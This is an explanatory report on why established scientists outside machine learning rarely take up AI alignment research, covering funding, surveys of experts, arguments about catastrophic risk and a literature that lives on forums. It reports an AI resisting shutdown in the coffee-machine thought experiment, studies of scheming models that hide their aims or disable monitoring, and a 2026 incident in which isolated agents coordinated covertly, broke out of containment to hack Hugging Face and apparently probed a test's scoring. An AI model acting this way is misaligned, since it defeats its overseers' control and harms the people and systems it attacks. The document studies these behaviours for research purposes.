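# Barriers facing established researchers outside machine learning who consider alignment work

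## What alignment work asks of a researcher from another field

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, which also covers testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and protecting against misuse. Some alignment questions touch on psychology, economics or biology, and some funders now ask for researchers from those disciplines. Few established scientists outside machine learning (the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data) have taken up the subject.

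Questions in alignment are often easy to state, such as what an AI model has learned. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can simply read off from them what the program knows or how it reaches a decision. In Be Giant's September 2026 profile *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman asks how anyone can look at that "pile of numbers" and extract what the system has learned.

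Alignment researchers also study how people can check work they could not have done themselves. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the ratings become less useful when the answers are too hard for the raters to judge. One proposal, called debate, sets two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that the judge can recognise flaws they would never have found alone. Economists who study how clients deal with better-informed experts would know this problem, as would psychologists who study judgement.

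Alignment researchers also ask whether a system that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. A model may have learned a goal that matched the intended one in every training example but departs from it in new conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, divides the subject into how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and how to stop such actions when a system does attempt them. It argues that the work is urgent because today's methods will probably not suffice for later systems, and because small experiments already show signs of AI acting against its intended objectives. People disagree about how worrying this is, and a newcomer has to decide what they think before doing much else.

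### Where the work is done, and how big the field is

Companies, non-profits, universities and governments all employ people on these questions. The companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, run their own safety teams. Non-profits include Redwood Research and Apollo Research. *AI safety technical research* lists university groups at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. This guide comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. Among governments, Britain has UK AISI and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

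The balance of alignment research has shifted away from universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI, gives several reasons. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, companies keep their best models closed, and academic publication is too slow for people who expect human-level AI within a few years. Reputation also played a part. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

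The field remains small. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). A September 2025 count of staff at known organisations found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. Both totals cover more than alignment, but they leave out many Chinese groups and academics who work on relevant problems without using the label. They may also undercount the listed organisations, since a researcher at one Berkeley centre listed with ten people replied that the true figure was nearer eighteen. Most relevant to a scientist from another discipline, only two of some 70 technical organisations are classed as interdisciplinary in the count, with about ten staff between them.

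Funding is growing much faster than the headcount did. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main one. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders, and its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of these entries are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin also lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, about $50 million more than the funder's own figure,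 possibly because the two define the field differently.

Coefficient Giving, a funder, says the field now has more promising projects than people to work on them. In the same announcement, it warns that it will continue to reject many proposals, including good ones. Still, the shortage of people should encourage a scientist who is thinking of joining.

### What the work requires

According to 80,000 Hours, most technical safety research falls between the empirical and the theoretical. Empirical researchers run experiments on current models, which takes a lot of programming. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that do not yet exist, often by proving theorems or building formal frameworks. 80,000 Hours says both need a quantitative background. It cites a rough test from Google DeepMind, under which an aspiring research engineer who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in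 a few hundred hours, and who shares the team's interests, will probably get an interview. It also reports that exceptionally talented people have moved into safety research from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year.

The guide mostly addresses people who are still choosing a career, so it fits a senior psychologist or biologist badly, and parts of it date from 2022 and 2023. It separates research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry the projects out. Leads depend less on programming than on research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. A scientist with twenty years of practice has plenty of research taste in one domain, but lacks the practical skills that contributors learn early and a feel for which questions matter in alignment. AI tools that write code have probably reduced the programming skill needed since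 the guide appeared, but they help less with judging which alignment questions are still worth pursuing.

The British government's fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, asks for contributions from the cognitive sciences, learning theory and information theory because, UK AISI writes, progress "won't come from one discipline alone". Its first 60 projects span mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. This is evidence of an opening for outsiders, but a project's subject need not be its leader's home field. A computer scientist, for example, can lead a project in economics. On the whole, grants seem to be more open to outsiders than jobs are.

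### Four degrees of involvement

A mid-career or senior researcher whose work has been outside machine learning (an "outside researcher" from here on) has options between ignoring alignment and joining the field.

Collaborating from the home field is the lightest form of involvement. Researchers keep their post and most of their existing research programme, and bring a method or a body of knowledge to a particular project, often working with a partner who knows the models. The Alignment Project funds this kind of work. UK AISI reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project also offered computing resources and an alignment expert to discuss ideas with. Total funding stood at over £27 million in early 2026, including £5.6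 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

A leave or fellowship takes a researcher away for a fixed time, with a post to return to. MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, now offers a Residency of 6 to 24 months that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Residents must spend at least a third of their time at an office in London, Berkeley or Washington, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The work is full-time, but MATS may consider academics on sabbatical for part-time places, case by case. It takes up to 30 residents a year and says it assesses applicants' work rather than the titles on their CVs. However, its examples of adjacent fields are machine learning, policy and governance, which are much closer to alignment than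 biology is. A shorter MATS fellowship, scheduled for January 19 to April 10, 2027 (MATS, 2026), would fit inside one term of leave and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

A researcher who turns part of a laboratory to alignment keeps their post but commits other people, such as the doctoral student whose thesis and first job will depend on the new topic. Student demand can also push a laboratory toward alignment. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe described in 2024 how students looking for advisers drew some specialists in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal parts do. Those specialists came from a closely related field, and it is unknown whether students in biology or economics have a similar influence.

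A researcher who moves for good makes alignment their main work, usually at a new institution. Tsimerman is the most prominent recent case. He won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in July 2026, then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026). By September he had instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, a German newspaper interview with Tsimerman, that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Coefficient Giving approved the institute's first $10 million twelve days after the first conversation.

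His route is a poor guide for most people because mathematicians were already in demand in theoretical alignment and few applicants have a Fields Medal. He had also followed AI with concern for a decade and co-written a 2025 paper on how it might kill everyone. Even so, Be Giant still described him in September as a professor at Toronto, so a move "for good" may well be reversible.

### The tasks, and what stands in the way at each

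The obstacles researchers meet depend on how involved they become. Some affect anyone who considers alignment work, while others arise only with a grant or contract.

| Task | What stands in the way | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control | Everyone |
| Reading the literature | Much work appears first on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites with a vocabulary of their own | Everyone |
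| Finding a problem | Few questions come in a form that shows an expert from elsewhere what would count as an answer | Everyone; least, those who join an existing project |
| Getting models and computing power | Companies hold the frontier models, and experiments cost money | Those who run experiments |
| Publishing | Journals in the home field and venues in AI have different ideas of sound method | Everyone who finishes a study |
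| Leaving or keeping the home field | A reputation earned on one topic may not carry over to another | Mostly those who turn a laboratory or move |
| Paying for the work | Universities take a share of grants for buildings and administration, which not every funder will cover in full | Those who stay at a university |
| Choosing whose money to accept | Much of it comes from AI companies and from donors close to effective altruism | Anyone with a grant or a salary from the field |
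| Taking a post | Selection, pay, a few expensive cities, visas | Those who take leave or move |
| Working with the community | Colleagues may share friends, funders and assumptions that a newcomer does not | Mostly those who take leave or move |
| Keeping one's standing | Colleagues at home may think the subject fringe | Everyone; most, those who hope to return |

The tasks at the top of the table come before any contact with a funder or employer. A researcher who reads two forum posts, finds them baffling and returns to their usual work has met a barrier that will not appear in any application form or staff list.

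### What kind of evidence exists

The barriers are hard to study. Alignment organisations publish grant terms, application numbers and job requirements, which are good evidence of what they offer but weaker evidence of who gets through. Journalists' interviews add motives and complaints, mostly from insiders. The people Transformer quotes, for example, run safety organisations or do AI research. Citation records cover scientists of every kind who change topic, so they are evidence about alignment only by analogy. A few newcomers have described online what put them off, including unexplained jargon and doubt about how much programming the work takes, but they had at least reached an introductory course or opened a forum account.

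Most surveys sample people who have already entered the field or asked for career advice about it. One, for example, covered 93 researchers already working on safety and ethics. There appears to be no published survey of why established scientists outside machine learning stayed out of the field.

Because of this gap, surveys of entrants probably tend to overstate late obstacles, such as pay and location, and understate early ones. A scientist who finds the case for catastrophic risk unconvincing, or cannot follow the literature, drops out early and is not surveyed. One who gets a job offer and then runs into a visa problem is much more likely to appear in the data.

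The 740 or more applicants whom UK AISI turned down would be a better sample than any so far, since many of them presumably hold posts in other disciplines and none of them got the money. But they too had read the call and thought it worth a proposal. Only a sample from the staff lists of psychology, biology or economics departments would include researchers who didn't apply, some of whom have never heard of alignment research and so haven't faced any of the barriers in the table.

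## Judging whether catastrophic AI risk deserves one's time

Many alignment researchers give catastrophic AI risk as their main reason for doing the work. Researchers in other fields who find that risk implausible have less reason to interrupt a productive research programme, especially if their colleagues would think less of them for it. To judge the risk, researchers must assess claims about systems that nobody has built yet, and specialists disagree sharply about those claims.

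In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to judge the risk. He had always worried more about climate change, and he put off reading about AI partly because being convinced would have given him moral responsibilities he preferred to avoid. He then agreed to advise Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried he should be.

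Gowers pictures the debate as layers, with the objections that occur to anyone in the first few minutes at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects one reason was that he had offered little beyond the bottom layer. Other established scholars probably make the same mistake. Their first thoughts about a problem in their own field are usually good, and they have no easy way of noticing when this stops being true.

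### The argument in steps

The case for catastrophic AI risk combines three claims. The first is that AI systems will outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research, and that companies will let them act with little supervision because that is profitable. The second is that training will leave some of these systems with goals their developers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to detect those goals by inspecting the systems. The third is that people will notice the problem too late, fail to agree on a response, or find that the system can get around their controls.

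The claim about goals rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls money or computing power. A system with a harmless-sounding goal may therefore have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even though nobody gave it those aims.

A sceptic can doubt any of the three claims, and modest differences in the probabilities people assign to them multiply. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each a 10% chance arrives at one in a thousand. Two careful people can therefore reach estimates that differ more than a hundredfold without either holding an unusual view of any single claim.

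Doubts about AI's capabilities often start from the poor record of AI predictions. In Fake Nous' *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer recalls that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the world champion, but in 1997, almost three decades after their deadline. Sceptics have also been wrong. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that until the week he first tried ChatGPT he had insisted no language model would be any good without some grounding in the physical world.

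*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that spring of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A researcher who is 45 now would be 69 in 2050, the later of the two dates. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

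### Whether a capable AI would want power

Scholars outside machine learning most often object to the claim about goals. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), separates intelligence, the ability to find new means to an end, from the ends themselves. He argues that people who expect clever machines to seize power are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence in general.

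Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and in some social species intelligence helped individuals dominate others. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they need not have such an instinct. Zador and LeCun point out that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and females do not seek dominance.

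Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered them in a public exchange on Facebook soon afterwards. He described a simple mathematical model of a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the machine off, but it can press a button that disables that person first. Its best strategy includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it emotions, hatred or a survival instinct. Zador replied that a real robot would risk retaliation, so killing people would rarely be its best plan. LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes.

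Russell countered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objective, as when social media firms told their software to maximise clicks. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in the odds they would accept. Zador and LeCun seemed content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell did not. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

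Russell's reply rebuts the claim that intelligence brings a lust for power, which he and his allies never made. It does not show that real systems will resemble the coffee machine. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, makes explicit the assumption that these systems will always act to maximise one fixed quantity. Such an agent has reason to control anything that affects the quantity, which puts it in conflict with everyone else who needs the same resources. A sceptic can grant all of this and still doubt that training produces such agents, since people have goals and mostly do not pursue them to the exclusion of everything else.

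More recent critics focus on the same point. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, responds to Yudkowsky's book. It accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but objects to the book's proposal to reason about AI as though it had desires, whether or not it really has any. Gowers made a similar objection in his conversation with Yudkowsky, and now regards it as an opening argument that already has well-known answers.

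Evolutionary biologists and philosophers of biology disagree about whether AI systems have escaped natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have compared AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people choose the traits they want, including docility. Biologists and AI scholars jointly disputed this in PNAS, warning of "evolvable AI". Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?*, answering the title's question with "nothing much". Much depends on whether developers keep choosing which systems spread or systems that copy themselves begin to compete without anyone choosing, a question biologists are well placed to study.

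Zador shows that someone can reject the takeover scenario and still care about alignment. In the interview with Middlebrooks, he named three large questions on which biology might help AI and called alignment, in some sense, the most fundamental. He meant how animals balance many objectives at once, such as eating and avoiding predators. This is narrower than the usual meaning, but alignment researchers also need to know how a system should weigh competing objectives.

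### Bottlenecks in laboratories and in the economy

Another objection accepts that an AI might have bad goals but asks how it would carry them out. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, discusses engineered viruses in *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. Pouring the pieces onto the floor does not join them, and someone would still have to produce and spread a virus designed on a computer.

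Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replies in the same article that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since many scientists already take advice from AI on which experiments to run. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, suggests that an AI could use an automated laboratory instead of a human accomplice. Xing's point still matters because each physical step takes time and gives people a chance to notice, which lowers the odds that oversight fails. It doesn't affect the claims about capability or goals.

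The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a broader version of the point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back growth, however good machines become at everything else. If they are right, AI will transform the economy more slowly than its capabilities suggest, and governments and researchers will have longer to respond. But their model is about economic output, and some harms from AI, such as its use to break into a power grid, don't depend on growth.

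In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones observed that the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and argued that comparable spending against AI risk could be worthwhile. An economist can therefore expect slow growth from AI and still think its danger justifies a large investment.

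### Whether anyone can test the claims

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Vesti.bg that scientific claims must be refutable or they resemble religious arguments. Her standard will appeal to most experimental scientists, and forecasts of extinction fail it. No experiment can refute a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and ten years without extinction would not refute it either.

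Researchers can test parts of the argument for catastrophic AI risk, just as climate scientists study nuclear winter without a nuclear war. They can check whether a model pursues goals its training was not meant to produce, whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, and whether human overseers notice such behavior. Much of this work concerns "scheming", in which an AI system pursues aims that it hides from its overseers.

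In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at UK AISI, doubted the quality of that work and compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers at the time reported that chimpanzees were combining signs into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project that raised a chimpanzee named Nim, later studied the video recordings and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers and responding to their prompts.

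Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming, where researchers attribute human traits to the system, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count as evidence against it. They think a model that appears to plot in a contrived story may be continuing the story, much as the chimpanzee Nim was following his teachers' cues.

Defenders of the research can reply that models are easier to test than chimpanzees. An experimenter can put a model through the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence of the instructions, and compare the results. Developers also have reason to worry about a model that disables its own monitoring, whether it "intends" to or is acting out a familiar plot. These arguments work for harm that a system does by itself in one episode. They work less well for the prediction that a system will behave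 well for months and then turn on its overseers, because that prediction depends on the system having a stable aim. Summerfield and colleagues asked for better controls and clearer hypotheses rather than an end to the work, and experimental psychologists have long experience of supplying both.

### Whether present harms matter more

Some scholars object less to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe than to the attention it gets. In 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Narayanan has since developed his view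 with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a tool that spreads through society as earlier technologies did.

The usual reply is that the stakes are very large. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians together cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. Such estimates are easy to produce but hard to check. They assume that the work helps, leave out how much one additional mathematician would contribute, and would justify almost any project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction. Gowers also reports Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI would probably achieve far more than theory, especially in the short term.

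Outside researchers usually face a narrower choice than whether to work on present or future AI risks, because their expertise suits some problems better than others. A political scientist who studies monopolies may contribute more to questions about who controls AI than to questions about AI systems' goals. A psychologist who studies how people check other people's work could help with both present and future risks, since a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic program and a laboratory that relies on a deceptive AI need much the same kind of checking.

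### What surveys of experts have found

Someone who lacks time to work through the arguments may prefer to ask what specialists think, but specialists' answers depend heavily on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked for a single greatest worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked people how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked for probabilities of harm at defined levels. Surveys by two news outlets followed in autumn 2026. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the one by the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes,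 in Romanian, the one by the news site Cybernews.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they judged | People from outside machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers; about 8% of those contacted responded | June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Some scientists who apply AI and social scientists who study it |
| Field | 111 of 1,090 people contacted | Published 2025 | Agreement with nine statements | Almost none; respondents needed training, experience or publications in the field |
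| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts in 37 countries | September–November 2025 | Probability of five levels of harm by 2030, for 24 risks | Policy and governance specialists with a record in AI risk |
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | November 2026 | Risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | At least three mathematicians |
| Cybernews | 103 authors of AI papers | 1–9 October 2026 | Plausibility of a major risk to humanity from self-improving AI within five years | None mentioned |

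Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question from O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common answers. The researchers counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately, so combining these with existential risk gives at most about 8%. They conclude that most AI researchers see AI as a normal technology. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

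O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They object that asking for a number treats respondents as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Asking for a probability produces a figure even from people who had never considered the matter, while asking for one worry hides every concern but the largest. The share of AI researchers concerned about catastrophe is probably between 3% and 40%, and neither method can narrow that range much.

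The people Field surveyed can sound worried or dismissive, depending on which result is reported. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. A person can hold all three views, since concern about a risk is compatible with thinking that others exaggerate it.

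In Field's survey, 21% of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract reports this finding, the survey's most quoted, as only 21% having "heard of" the concept. Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

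Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but his experiment gives that idea little support. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on opinions afterwards. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the correlation between familiarity and concern could equally arise because worried people read more about safety and so learn its jargon. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship programme as Field, which sharpens the contrast between them and the other participants.

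Saeri and colleagues obtained the most alarming numbers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming governments and companies take no further measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance, falling to 9% with cost-effective precautions.

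"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A large enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. According to Saeri and colleagues, a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and forecasters put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues also cite that tournament for a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. These figures describe different events, so a reader will learn little from comparing "10% catastrophe" with "3% extinction".

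Saeri and colleagues caution that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their study also excluded almost anyone who had not already worked on AI risk for years.

Svenska Dagbladet's question about extinction or a permanent loss of control drew the widest range of answers. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni. People outside machine learning can therefore be more alarmed than those inside it. But Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, also works at Chalmers, so the three high answers may reflect shared conversations more than separate judgements.

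In the Cybernews survey, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Still, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

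None of these surveys measured what biologists, economists or psychologists in general believe. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed some scientists from other disciplines, but only those who had co-written AI papers, and did not compare answers by discipline. Outside researchers therefore have no figure showing whether their doubts are typical.

### What the incidents of 2026 change

All the larger surveys came before July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

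The break-in weakens the argument that nobody would be foolish enough to leave out safeguards. OpenAI had isolated the agents, but the isolation failed. Oversight was also slow. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face made it public on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to the company's technical report. Because nobody staged the episode to see whether the agents would misbehave, the objection that experimenters scripted the misbehaviour is weaker here than against laboratory studies of scheming.

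It is much weaker evidence of a wish for power. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Russell's coffee machine is a fair comparison, since the agents had a narrow objective and pursued it by means that nobody had approved. They were also taking part in a hacking test, so it was natural to try breaking into computers. The warning from ape-language research still applies, because "trying to find out" is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did.

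The break-in also doesn't answer Xing's objection, because stealing access to a company's computers is a long way from producing a virus, and OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them. A sceptic about oversight could count the containment as a success, while a pessimist could reply that more capable agents might have done more with the extra week.

Opinion about catastrophic AI risk has shifted faster than the evidence. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had drawn over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Vesti.bg reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. In Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*,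 Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, called the risk low but impossible to rule out. He expects AI progress to slow and complained that too few outside observers get to examine the systems.

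## Reading a literature that lives on forums

Scientists usually start on a new subject by scanning its main journals and conferences, but this works badly for alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compiled 3,555 papers to compare AI safety with AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They took all the ethics papers from two conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection of reviewed papers by searching the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A researcher from another field would have to do a similar search without knowing which websites to check.

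### How the writing ended up online

Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago and wrote mostly for the internet. LessWrong opened in 2009 and became the main home for his essays. Many prominent researchers credit those essays, or his long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

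Some early work appeared in academic venues. Steve Omohundro described instrumental convergence in a 2008 conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in a 2012 journal article, *The Superintelligent Will*. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues presented *Corrigibility* at a workshop in 2015. But the people who wanted to argue about the subject were already on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum, which admits members selectively, launched in 2018.

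Other work went to arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* there in 2016. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit that paper with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization* on arXiv and as a series of forum posts. Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a long report that researchers still discuss, as a Google document in 2021.

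AI companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites, where readers see only what the company has approved. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and posts, mostly to check how they would look. Another former OpenAI researcher thought it was much easier to get approval for claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides.

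### How much of it is on forums

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) is the best-known attempt to measure the literature. It covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum, and applied work mostly on arXiv. Counting items exaggerates the forum's share, since a post can be a few paragraphs long. But *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, describes another 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

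Those figures are four years old, and machine-learning conferences have since accepted far more of this work. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three largest conferences. The model labelled 9 papers as AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth comes from people outside the older safety community.

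Someone who reads only conference papers will learn a lot about interpretability and very little about the scenarios that motivate many alignment researchers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and counted 2,182 on safety. Only 28 (1.3%) dealt with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or "control" (keeping a system in check even if it has bad aims). The same four topics account for 101 of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong count, or about 4%. Both counts relied on a language model reading titles and abstracts, so neither is exact.

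Definitions matter even more than the choice of conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Its definition is much broader, and a newcomer who searches for "AI safety" in an academic database will probably find something closer to those articles than to the work described here.

### What a newcomer runs into

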